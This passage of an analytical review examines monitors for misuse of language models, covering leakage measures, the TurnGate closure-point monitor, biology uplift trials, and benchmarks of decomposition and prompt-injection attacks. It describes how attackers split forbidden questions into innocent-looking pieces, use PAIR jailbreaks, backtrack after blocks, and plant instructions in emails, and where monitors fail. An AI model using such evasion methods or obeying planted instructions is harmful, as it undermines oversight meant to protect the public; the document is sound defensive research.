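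A second version avoids storing every question. For each region of the original tree, it keeps only the lowest and highest values the customer has tried for each input and credits the customer with everything in between. Two questions far apart in a region can therefore count for more than hundreds close together, which a simple count of questions would not show.

The monitor described by Kesarwani and colleagues could compare a customer's copy of a secret model with the original, because the model's owner already had it. A hospital that audits its own database has the same advantage, but a company watching for weapons projects does not.

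### Leakage from a language model

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* carries this line of work over to language models. It measures an attack by how much more confident the attacker becomes in the correct answer to a forbidden question. The measure is called impermissible information leakage:

leakage = belief after × log (belief after ÷ belief before)

Here "belief" is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% is a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it leaves the attacker with almost no idea of the answer. The formula therefore multiplies by the belief after the attack, which makes the leakage only 0.02. The formula also accounts for the attacker's baseline, so a rise from 80% to 90% is a leakage of only 0.11.

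Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage on biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They chose questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. A small model acted as the attacker and questioned a larger one, while the same filter checked every question and answer. One attack split the forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, and the other used PAIR, an established method of tricking a model into giving the forbidden answer directly.

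On the biology questions, splitting produced an average leakage of 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for PAIR. The filter also flagged splitting less often. With the first attacking model, it raised an average of 0.34 flags per biology attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR, and each attack typically took six exchanges. Splitting's advantage was less certain in chemistry, where the difference with the first model could easily have been due to chance.

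### A limit on total leakage

Glukhov and colleagues then define what a defence would have to guarantee. A censorship mechanism is any rule, possibly a random one, that changes the model's answers before the user sees them. A (k, ε) mechanism keeps the expected leakage over k exchanges at or below ε, whichever k questions the attacker asks and for every starting belief in a specified set. This limits only the average, so leakage in a single run can still exceed ε.

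Checking every possible set of k questions is impractical, so they look for a limit on single answers that carries over to many. If each answer leaks at most ε, then:

total leakage ≤ k × ε + a term for dependence between the answers

The extra term is zero in some cases, such as when the fact the attacker wants to learn completely determines every answer. The limits on single answers then add up.

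The extra term is not zero when the pieces are useful only in combination. Suppose the code to a safe is the last digit of the sum of two random digits. Either digit alone leaves all ten codes equally likely, so neither answer leaks anything and k × ε is zero. The two digits together give the code, so the whole leak is in the extra term, and a tally that added up the leakage of single answers would stay at zero. Harmful projects may well contain combinations like this, which is a good reason to test for sufficiency as well as adding points.

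The result assumes a mechanism with no memory, because an attacker can open a new conversation. Even in the convenient cases, such a mechanism has to keep every answer below 0.01 to keep the total across 100 questions below 1. The same limit applies to a person who asks only one question. A monitor with a reliable tally wouldn't have to divide the allowance in advance. It could answer a user normally until they had used most of it, provided it could tell which requests were theirs.

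### What the limit costs harmless users

To show that a mechanism of this kind is possible, Glukhov and colleagues borrow a trick from surveys on sensitive subjects. The service returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty or otherwise useless reply the rest of the time, where

t = ε ÷ the worst leakage that any single answer could cause

and t is never more than 1. If the worst answer would leak 2 and the limit is 0.1, the service gives a real answer one time in 20. A harmless user then gets 5% of the model's normal usefulness wherever the rule applies. To spread the same 0.1 over ten questions, the service would have to give a real answer one time in 200.

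A cleverer mechanism can do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on what a harmless user can learn from any mechanism that meets the guarantee. The limit is ε plus an amount that depends on how far the user's question differs from an attacker's and how much the answers raise confidence in permitted conclusions. A cook loses little because recipes have nothing to do with weapons. The vaccine researcher needs the same knowledge as the attacker, so the difference between their questions is close to zero and the researcher can learn little more than the attacker.

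No provider could run the survey trick as it stands, because it would need to know every forbidden answer, what attackers might already believe and the most that any possible question could leak. The proof is more useful than the mechanism. It shows that no defence can block an attacker completely without also affecting a researcher, at least when both want the same information and the service treats them alike.

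### TurnGate: learning to find the closure point

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, used examples to train a monitor called TurnGate to recognise sufficiency. TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the new question and the draft answer, then either passes or blocks the draft. In their set-up, a block ends the conversation.

They define the closure turn as the first turn at which all this material contains enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal, and set it to infinity if that never happens. An ideal monitor passes everything before the closure turn and blocks at that turn. If the model answers the same questions with details in one conversation and generalities in another, the two conversations can have different closure turns, or one may never reach closure.

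The examples come from 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests in a public collection, half on chemistry and half on cybersecurity. The harmless requests were chosen to use the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones. An automated attacker pursued each harmful request over several turns with GPT-5.2, basing each question on the previous answers. A judge model that was given the goal graded progress on a four-step scale from refusal to full success. The conversation ended at the first turn with full success, called the closure turn. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the material was sufficient at that turn and insufficient one turn earlier. Each request has 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

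TurnGate is a small 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, that Shen and colleagues trained in two stages. They first taught it to copy the correct decision at each turn, giving more serious mistakes more weight. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for passing drafts before closure and for blocking at closure, and penalized it for missing the closure turn, blocking a harmless conversation or blocking too soon.

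On conversations that grew from requests outside the training data, the results were as follows.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate after the first stage only | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same small model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
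| GPT-5.2, reading questions only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and answers | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard, a standard safety filter | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time, about half of them at the right turn and half too early. The same small model blocked more than twice as many harmless conversations when its training labels marked only which conversations were harmful, not the turn at which they became harmful.

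Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor has to read the draft answers. Their reasoning is sound, but the table is weak evidence for this claim. The version of GPT-5.2 that read only the questions missed far fewer attacks than the version that also read the answers, but it blocked twice as many harmless conversations. The two versions had different instructions, and neither had TurnGate's training. A fair test would retrain TurnGate without the answers.

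### False alarms and persistent attackers

A false-positive rate of 16.6% is too high for general use. The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, because the harmless conversations in this test resemble attacks by design, but people who work in chemistry and security have conversations like these every day. In one of the harmless test conversations, a user asked about the sociology of drug trafficking. TurnGate allowed it, while three other monitors each blocked it at a different turn.

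Versions of TurnGate for a single subject did better than the general version. The chemistry version blocked 2.6% of harmless chemistry conversations and missed 11.8% of the attacks, while the cybersecurity version blocked 7.1% of harmless conversations and missed 20.8% of the attacks. A provider might therefore do better with several specialised monitors than with one general one.

Shen and colleagues also let the attacker respond to TurnGate's blocks by going back to an earlier point and trying another route. The attacker succeeded 26% of the time when allowed the fewest attempts, and just under 68% of the time when allowed five times as many. TurnGate did better than the alternatives. With the larger number of attempts, the attacker succeeded about 77% of the time against a monitor that judges the user's intention.

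Part of the reason may be that TurnGate makes a new decision at each question, based on the history that leads to it, rather than keeping a full tally. If the attacker abandons one route and starts another, that history no longer includes the answers from the abandoned route, although the attacker still has them. A permanent record of the parts supplied would still include them.

### Does TurnGate measure capability or intent?

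Shen and colleagues describe their task as detecting malicious intent, but their training target is the turn at which the information becomes sufficient. A monitor that only tallied capability would stop an honest user and an attacker at the same turn if both had received the same information.

TurnGate's training data don't follow that rule. The test for sufficiency compares a conversation with a particular harmful goal, and the harmless conversations have no such goal. Shen and colleagues therefore gave every harmless conversation a closure turn of infinity without checking whether its contents would suffice for some harmful purpose. TurnGate would have been trained to pass the vaccine researcher's conversation if it had been among the harmless ones, and to block the impostor's identical conversation if it had been among the harmful ones. In practice the harmless requests had different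 aims from the harmful ones, so the test provides little evidence about people who need the same information for opposite reasons.

The early blocks also suggest a mixture. A monitor that measured only sufficiency should not block a conversation before it was sufficient, yet TurnGate did so in 41% of attacks. It may have overestimated how much the attacker already had, or predicted where the conversation was heading. The second stage of training raised the share of early blocks from 28% to 41%, probably because the penalty for a miss made early blocking safer.

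In one of the published examples, a user asks about protecting cryptocurrency payments and then, at the third turn, asks how to build the same features into a phishing site. TurnGate blocked at that turn, which was also the closure turn. A good estimate of intent should also have caught the request, because the user had just stated its purpose. An attacker who never states a harmful purpose is harder for either method to catch.

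Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, criticise TurnGate and similar monitors for looking backward. Their system, RECAST, predicts how many turns remain before a conversation becomes unsafe. It warned of 88.3% of coming violations, 2.4 turns ahead on average, and raised false alarms on 12.3% of harmless conversations. An early warning could stop the impostor before part 4 as well as part 5. But it depends on where the conversation seems to be going, so it is closer to an estimate of intent than to a tally. The false-alarm rate also rose with length, from 5.3% for conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% for those of eight or more, which is a concern for a monitor that has to follow users for months.

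As a defence, RECAST reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 71.5% to 45.9%, about as much as *THRD* did in the same test. *THRD* did far worse there than in its own earlier tests. X-Teaming succeeded against it 45.9% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 1.6% in the earlier tests.

### Who writes the list of parts?

Sun and colleagues could keep an exact tally because they built the harmful tasks themselves and knew every part. For a real weapons project, only specialists could list the necessary parts, and the list would itself be dangerous, because a document that names them all and marks the difficult ones is close to a plan. The provider would have to restrict it to a few trusted people, so outsiders could hardly check whether it was complete or whether it included harmless parts that would get ordinary users into trouble.

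Even with a perfect list, a monitor needs a program that can determine whether an answer supplies part 4. An answer may give only half of part 4, or describe it correctly but too vaguely for a beginner, and the sufficiency test must still return yes or no.

Shen and colleagues avoid the list by giving a language model the harmful goal and asking it to judge whether the material achieves it. This takes much less work and applies to any goal that someone can put into words, but the closure point then depends on the model's judgment. They acknowledge that the point can change with the choice of judge and with what the attacker already knows, and they describe their labels as estimates. A judge model that is unreliable on the chemistry may also rate a confident, detailed answer as sufficient when it isn't.

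Novel projects are harder still. Someone who finds a new route to a known harm may never complete the set that a sufficiency test built on the old route checks for. A points tally is more robust because the new route may still use some of the same difficult parts. If the harm itself is new, there may be no list and no goal to give the judge.

TurnGate isn't given the goal when it is in use, so its results give some idea of how far learning from examples can fill that gap. A version that Shen and colleagues trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, while a version trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%. In the other direction, a version trained only on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks and blocked 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations. What TurnGate learns in one field therefore partly carries over to another, but even these tests used familiar kinds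 of harm and the same automated attacker.

A provider could instead ask a strong model to read a user's whole record and work out what harm the user could now do with the help received. This needs no fixed list, and it might catch a project that no expert had thought of. But the more possible harms the model considers, the more likely it is to find one that a harmless user's record would allow. Someone who has studied chemistry with the same assistant for four years may well have received enough help to cause serious harm without ever wanting to.

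Experts will also add parts to their lists that some users have already received. A monitor that keeps only each user's total can't identify which users have a newly listed part. It can correct the tally only if the provider has also kept the old answers, or at least a detailed record of what they contained.

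## How much an answer adds to what a person could already do

The points in the five-part project were invented, but a real monitor needs a reason to give part 4 four points and a textbook part only one. The same hazardous fact can help one person much more than another, and a monitor that gave every such fact equal weight would miss this difference. An explanation of part 4 teaches nothing to a specialist who has done that step many times, but it may save a student months of work. The answer also adds nothing for anyone who would otherwise have gotten the same explanation from a search engine or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the provider's filters.

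Uplift depends on the answer, the person and what else the person could have used. A monitor can read the answer, but it usually has little information about the person and none about the other resources they are using.

Novices gain more than experts from a basic explanation, but advanced help is useful only to someone who knows enough to apply it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, experts can use AI agents to test far more designs than before. A specialist may therefore gain a lot from an agent that does the work, even if they would learn nothing from an explanation.

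### A ratio and a difference

Vaccaro and colleagues propose an experiment with at least three conditions to measure "harmful capability uplift", the gain over conventional tools. Some people or teams do a task with search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools, while others do it with an AI system. The AI system also does the task alone, which shows whether the people working with it contributed anything or just passed on its output. Using a real attack would be unethical, so participants do a safe substitute task, and the researchers have to check that results on the substitute predict results on similar tasks.

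Their main measure is a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance with ordinary tools

A ratio of 1 means no gain, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with AI. If nobody can do the task without AI and someone can do it with AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

Brown and colleagues subtract instead, and they use models in place of human participants:

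misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

The weak, unguarded model answers harmful questions directly, but often wrongly. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who combined the strong model's answers to harmless-looking questions could complete many more harmful tasks than the weak model alone. They kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, so the result shows that this kind of uplift is possible but not how common it is.

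The ratio and the difference can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. Help that raises a success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% has a ratio of 5 and a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Help that raises it from 40% to 80% has a ratio of 2 and a difference of 40 points. Among 1,000 attackers, the first would produce 4 extra successes and the second 400. A provider deciding what to withhold should therefore give more weight to the difference. The ratio is more useful for comparing studies that score performance in different ways.

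### What trials with novices have measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how researchers produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions.

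The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, whereas "uplift" implies a ratio above 1. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

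There were nine successes in total, so chance could easily explain the difference. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

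Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that trials should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold gain. Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to detect modest effects reliably, but its interval excludes a fivefold gain on a typical task. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but poor evidence that they did not help.

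A smaller trial suggests the opposite. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants attempted a common three-day procedure in which bacteria make a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed it on the first attempt, as did one of the five with only the internet. With groups this small, one person changes the completion rate by 20 percentage points. An expert also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the trial a pilot and do not claim a statistically significant result.

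Novices have gained much more on computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts with only the internet, and novices with models beat those experts on three. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which means many participants got less from the models than they could have.

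The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar effect for written plans. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that used only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with models, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

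Transformer also quotes an internal finding by the institute that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. The finding describes how novices perform with AI, but uplift also depends on how many would succeed without it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55% of the internet-only group completed a cell-growing task that the researchers had expected to be difficult.

Models helped a lot on a screen but little at the bench, perhaps because laboratory work requires practical skill that text cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues found another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026. They reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks, which began with choosing materials, a step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing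 correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and only 29 people used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

Bad advice from the models caused part of the trouble, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial's estimate is therefore probably too low for current models, but finding out by how much would require another trial.

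### From a group average to a single answer

A tally requires the value of one answer to one user, which even an up-to-date trial would not provide. People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the whole trial. Hong and colleagues compared people who had all those answers with people who had none, so their result doesn't show which answers mattered. Dividing the total effect by 900 would assume that more answers bring more success. On the one task where they could test this, they found no clear sign that heavier users did better.

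Some answers set people back. Someone who follows wrong advice may end up further from success than if they had never asked, yet a monitor that scores answers by subject would still add points for the answer.

An average also doesn't show who gained. Suppose access to a model raises a group's success rate by one percentage point. Every member's chance may have risen by one point, or one person in a hundred may have gone from certain failure to certain success while the other 99 gained nothing. The results can't distinguish these cases, because each participant is tested either with the model or without it, never both. A provider worried about misuse would want to know who that one person was. Hong and colleagues looked for kinds of people who benefited more and found none, but 84% of their participants were in the bottom third of the scale of biology experience.

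How much an answer adds also depends on the order in which the user asks. Suppose a project needs both part 4 and part 5, and a user has the textbook parts but neither of these. If the user gets part 4 first, the project becomes possible only when part 5 arrives, so part 5 gets all the credit. If the user asks in the opposite order, part 4 gets all the credit. Even a perfect experiment on single answers would therefore produce two different weights for part 4. The provider could split the credit equally, but that would be a convention that no trial could confirm.

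People who run these trials know the results are hard to apply elsewhere. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had worked on human uplift studies, six of them mainly about biology, and grouped the difficulties by the kind of validity they threaten.

A study has construct validity if it measures what its designers meant to measure. Researchers have to limit a study to a few routes to harm, and one practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. Measured uplift also depends on what the control group can use. Some studies provide a search engine, while others provide human experts or other software, so two trials can report different uplift for the same model.

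A study has internal validity if the AI system caused the difference between the groups. People in a control group can easily use a chatbot anyway, and preventing this is much harder than preventing patients in a drug trial from obtaining an experimental drug. Providers may also update a model during a study without telling the researchers.

A study's result has external validity if it holds for other people and at other times. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives and perhaps much less patience. People's skill with AI also changes. A practitioner at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Paskov and colleagues add that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile users, about whom researchers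 can learn little from an average.

### Weights without a trial

Providers can't run a new trial for every model. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, and four frontier models came out while it was running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, using past trials as a guide. But there are few trials so far, and high test scores in 2025 did not lead to much success in the laboratory. For now, a provider that wants a tally needs a rougher way to set the weights.

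A monitor could use severity levels that experts assign in advance to each part of a project. This takes little effort, since the monitor only has to match each answer to an item on the experts' list. But severity usually refers to how bad the outcome could be, while uplift is how much the answer contributes to it. A well-known fact about a terrible weapon could get the highest severity level even though it adds nothing to what the person could already do.

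Experts could grade uplift instead, and Hong and colleagues' trial gives some idea of how accurate they would be. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would complete the core tasks. They expected a gain of 15 percentage points, but the trial found none. When planning the trial, the researchers also overestimated the difficulty of the cell-growing task and greatly underestimated that of two others. These errors are a bad sign for a points scale, which at least has to rank the parts correctly. Still, ranking two pieces of information by how hard they are to find is easier than predicting the outcome of an eight-week trial, so levels assigned by experts may work as a rough guide.

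A provider can also put each hazardous question to a weaker model without safeguards and count only what the strong model's answer adds. This applies Brown and colleagues' subtraction to one answer at a time. It needs no human participants, and the provider can replace the weaker model whenever a better open one appears. But the result can depend on which weaker model the provider picks, because if that model already gives the right answer, the strong model's answer adds nothing. Brown and colleagues mainly used a small model with 7 billion parameters, but they found similar uplift with other leading open-weight models.

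Comparing a strong model with a weaker one on each part of a project separately can understate the importance of reliability. Suppose a project has five parts, and the weaker model gets each right 80% of the time while the strong model gets each right 99% of the time, independently. A monitor might decide that the strong model adds little to any single part. But the weaker model gets all five right only 33% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong model. A novice may not be able to tell which of the weaker model's answers is wrong, so the difference could decide whether the project works.

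A provider could also score every answer by how much it would add for one imagined person, such as a novice who has some scientific education and can follow written instructions but has no specialist experience. The same answer then counts equally for every user, and nobody can lower their tally by claiming to know the material already. This suits a method designed to ignore what users say about themselves.

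Because the tally is so simple, it adds four points to the vaccine researcher's total for a step the researcher may carry out every week. It also understates how much the answer helps a trained attacker who is missing only part 5 and could finish the project with it.

The choice of novice matters too. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so the trial evidence applies best to people like them. If the review is right that university training increases the benefit, the imagined user should perhaps know more biology than most of them did. METR argues that researchers should start piloting studies of expert uplift, which are harder to design because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define. Until there are results, a cautious provider could score each answer for a novice, a trained scientist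 and a specialist, and use the highest of the three weights. That would cover both an agent's help to a specialist and a basic explanation to a beginner, but every user would reach the limit sooner.

I would expect a workable tally to need all of these substitutes at once.

Specifying the imagined user gives the experts a definite question. The provider can then use the weaker model to find items that the experts graded highly but anyone can get for free. The weights are still informed guesses, so the provider should leave some margin for error when setting the limit.

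### When open models catch up

Any weight based on uplift goes out of date as the alternatives improve. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The invented figures below show how this affects the measurement, using the success rate of someone with the best open model as the baseline.

| Situation | Baseline | With the provider's model | Difference | Ratio |
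|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 4.0 |
| The open model improves | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 1.1 |
| Both models improve | 85% | 95% | 10 points | 1.1 |

The provider's marginal uplift falls from 60 points to 10, although its model is no less helpful. Attackers succeed most often in the last row, where the measured uplift is still only 10 points.

The laboratory trials gave their control groups the internet but no AI, so they estimate how much AI adds to internet access, not how much an answer adds to what a person could already do. One company's model adds less than the trials estimate if its users could use a good open model instead.

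The argument for relaxing a provider's limits as its marginal uplift falls is that a refusal achieves little when the same help can be downloaded elsewhere. The attacker uses the other source, and people with a good reason to ask lose access to the better service they preferred. Paskov and colleagues warn that comparisons against an outdated baseline no longer reflect realistic conditions. A limit based on such a baseline would be stricter than the evidence supports.

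They also report the opposite worry, which one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem. If the baseline rises gradually, each new model seems to add almost nothing, and nobody notices how much more people can do than a few years earlier. Companies could also relax their limits in turn, each pointing to what the others already allow. An open model is also an imperfect replacement for a closed one, since some attackers would struggle to set it up. Those who stay with the closed service leave a record that a monitor can check.

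Each side is right about a different quantity. The difference between the two success rates measures how much one provider can prevent by refusing, while the success rate itself measures how much danger there is. If that rate is high because of open models, the remedy has to be something other than that provider's limits. A provider that tracks only the difference will miss growing danger, so it should track both.

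A better open model can be a reason for a provider that keeps a tally to tighten its limit. Suppose an open model begins to explain part 4 well. Withholding part 4 then no longer protects anything, and part 5 becomes the only part that an attacker cannot easily get elsewhere. The provider should treat everyone as already having part 4, supply it freely, and withhold part 5 even from someone who has never asked for anything else. If the provider only cut the weight of part 4 from four points to one, the textbook reader who asks for parts 4 and 5 would score 6 instead of 9, stay below the limit of 8, and receive both. Under the stricter rule, the vaccine researcher, who also needs part 5, would be refused it on the first request.

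## How monitors of both kinds have performed in tests

A misuse monitor has to work on long records in which most requests are harmless. Researchers have tested several monitors on such records, but nearly all of them score how suspicious the requests or actions look. TurnGate, which learns to recognise the closure point, comes closest to measuring supplied capability, but even its labels mixed capability with intent. There is therefore much more evidence about estimates of intent than about tallies of capability, and most of it comes from artificial conversations.

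### A buffer of suspicious questions

Brown and colleagues wanted harmful questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more dangerous. After filtering, they kept 50 questions on biology and fewer on cybersecurity. A weak model then split these questions into innocent-looking pieces. It also split ordinary WMDP questions, which leading models almost always answer, and the monitor had to tell the two sets of pieces apart.

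A single piece reveals little. Training on a fifth of the data raised the AUC of Llama-Guard-3-8B, the standard filter, from 0.60 to only 0.76 on these pieces. After the same kind of training, it reached 0.89 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a forbidden question directly.

Brown and colleagues then had the monitor store up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old. A monitor that rereads only the latest few dozen requests is easy to defeat, because enough ordinary questions will displace the harmful ones. The trained filter scored every request, and a second model read the stored ones and labelled the user harmful or harmless.

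The simulated users had histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single requests to 0.86 for classifying users. With the trained Llama-Guard as the second model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Performance therefore depended both on storing the right questions and on connecting them, which the larger model, Llama-3-70B, did much better.

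Mixing in harmless requests still caused many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90% of malicious users, only 13% to 19% of the buffer's flags were correct. When requests were judged one at a time, 16% of flags were correct if one request in ten was harmful, but only 0.3% were correct if one in a thousand was. This comparison favors the buffer because it judges users, and adding harmless requests makes harmful requests rarer without making malicious users rarer.

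The buffer falls somewhere between an intent estimate and a tally. It responds to hazardous subject matter, as a tally would, but it stores only questions. A refused question takes up the same space as one the model answered in full, and the monitor has no record of what the user learned. The textbook parts of the five-part project might never enter the buffer if they looked innocent. The vaccine researcher's questions about parts 4 and 5 probably would, and the second model would have to infer why the researcher asked them.

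Brown and colleagues say that a defender succeeds by flagging an attacker before the harmful task is complete. But a monitor could have a high AUC and still flag most attackers too late.

### Reading the requests in order

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which the timing of a flag does matter. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, includes harmful tasks for AI agents that the team split into series of harmless-looking requests, and people checked the results. The part that Pramod and colleagues later reused has 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful series has three to 13 requests, and a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable.

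After each request, the monitor that Chen and colleagues proposed reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal. It stops the conversation when this estimate of intent crosses a threshold. The monitor could not have measured what the user received, because the collection contains no answers.

The label is close to a closure point, but the scoring doesn't treat it as one. A flag counts as correct if it comes at or before the marked request, so a monitor gets full credit for stopping a harmful series at its first request. This suits an intent estimate, which should rise as early as the evidence allows, but it gives no extra credit to a tally that correctly flags only when the goal is almost within reach.

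Chen and colleagues tested ten models as monitors. Pramod and colleagues report that small models with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning in their prompts did better than specialised reasoning models and cost much less.

Pramod and colleagues reran the nine prompts and got less tidy results. With Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, the AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.96. The four prompts with worked examples each gave the highest possible suspicion score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could bring their false-positive rates below 10%. The rerun wasn't an exact repeat, because the monitor was also given the results of the agent's tool calls (commands to outside software, such as an email program).

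In the rerun, step-by-step reasoning made the monitor's output on Gemma 49 to 80 times as long but raised AUC by at most 0.036. On Qwen3.6 27B, it made the output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered AUC for all four kinds of prompt. A simpler monitor that reads the whole conversation kept an AUC above 0.9 even on a model with 2 billion parameters.

The amount a monitor has to read matters more for a provider that wants to follow users for months. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each new message reads about four times as much in total when the conversation doubles in length. Brown and colleagues' buffer avoids this by capping how much the second model has to read.

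### Judging requests or judging actions

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether a monitor should judge what people ask of an agent or what the agent does. They had Gemma write the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results for each series in DecomposedHarm. They then compared monitors that used the same model and the same conversation. One rated how malicious the user's tasks were taken together. Another rated how harmful the agent's latest action was, using the rest of the conversation only as context.

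On split-up tasks, the monitor that judged requests performed almost the same as the one that judged actions, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.952.

A second test used prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider hides an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as an email. The agent may obey the instruction as though it came from the user. The monitor that judged actions had an AUC of 0.985, while the one that judged the requests had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than chance.

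Every conversation in that test contains a planted malicious instruction, which the agent ignores in the harmless ones. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless conversations the top score because it reacted to the malicious text even when the agent ignored it.

This is good evidence that a provider shouldn't use one text-judging monitor for both threats, but weak evidence against estimating a user's intent. The user in a prompt injection attack is innocent whether or not the agent obeys the injected instructions, so even a perfect estimate of the user's intent couldn't distinguish the attacks that succeed from those that fail. A capability tally couldn't either, because the user has received nothing hazardous.

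The split-up tasks were also easier to detect than Brown and colleagues' biology questions. A monitor with no memory, which read only the agent's latest message, reached an AUC of 0.904. Reading the whole conversation added between 0.03 and 0.09 across nine models. Many of the pieces involve an agent doing something visibly wrong, such as logging in with somebody else's password, so a monitor doesn't need much history to flag them. Pramod and colleagues also made a harder version by inserting unrelated harmless requests, but this changed AUC by no more than 0.012 on Gemma. Memory should help more when each piece looks innocent, as in the biology test.

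### Flags that come before the harm

A high AUC doesn't show when the monitor would have intervened. Pramod and colleagues therefore defined a harm window, which runs from the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself until the agent carries out the step that achieves the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside this window.

In one example, an agent helps steal a company's financial data. At message 14, it drafts a deceptive email to the staff, but a flag there is too early to count because nobody has received the email. The window in which a flag counts opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. Most windows are shorter, with a median of 10 messages for split-up tasks and two for planted instructions.

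The table gives Gemma's results on split-up tasks, with the false-positive rate held to 10% or less.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful cases flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The user's tasks, given the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
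| Suspicious quotations that a first model picks out | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

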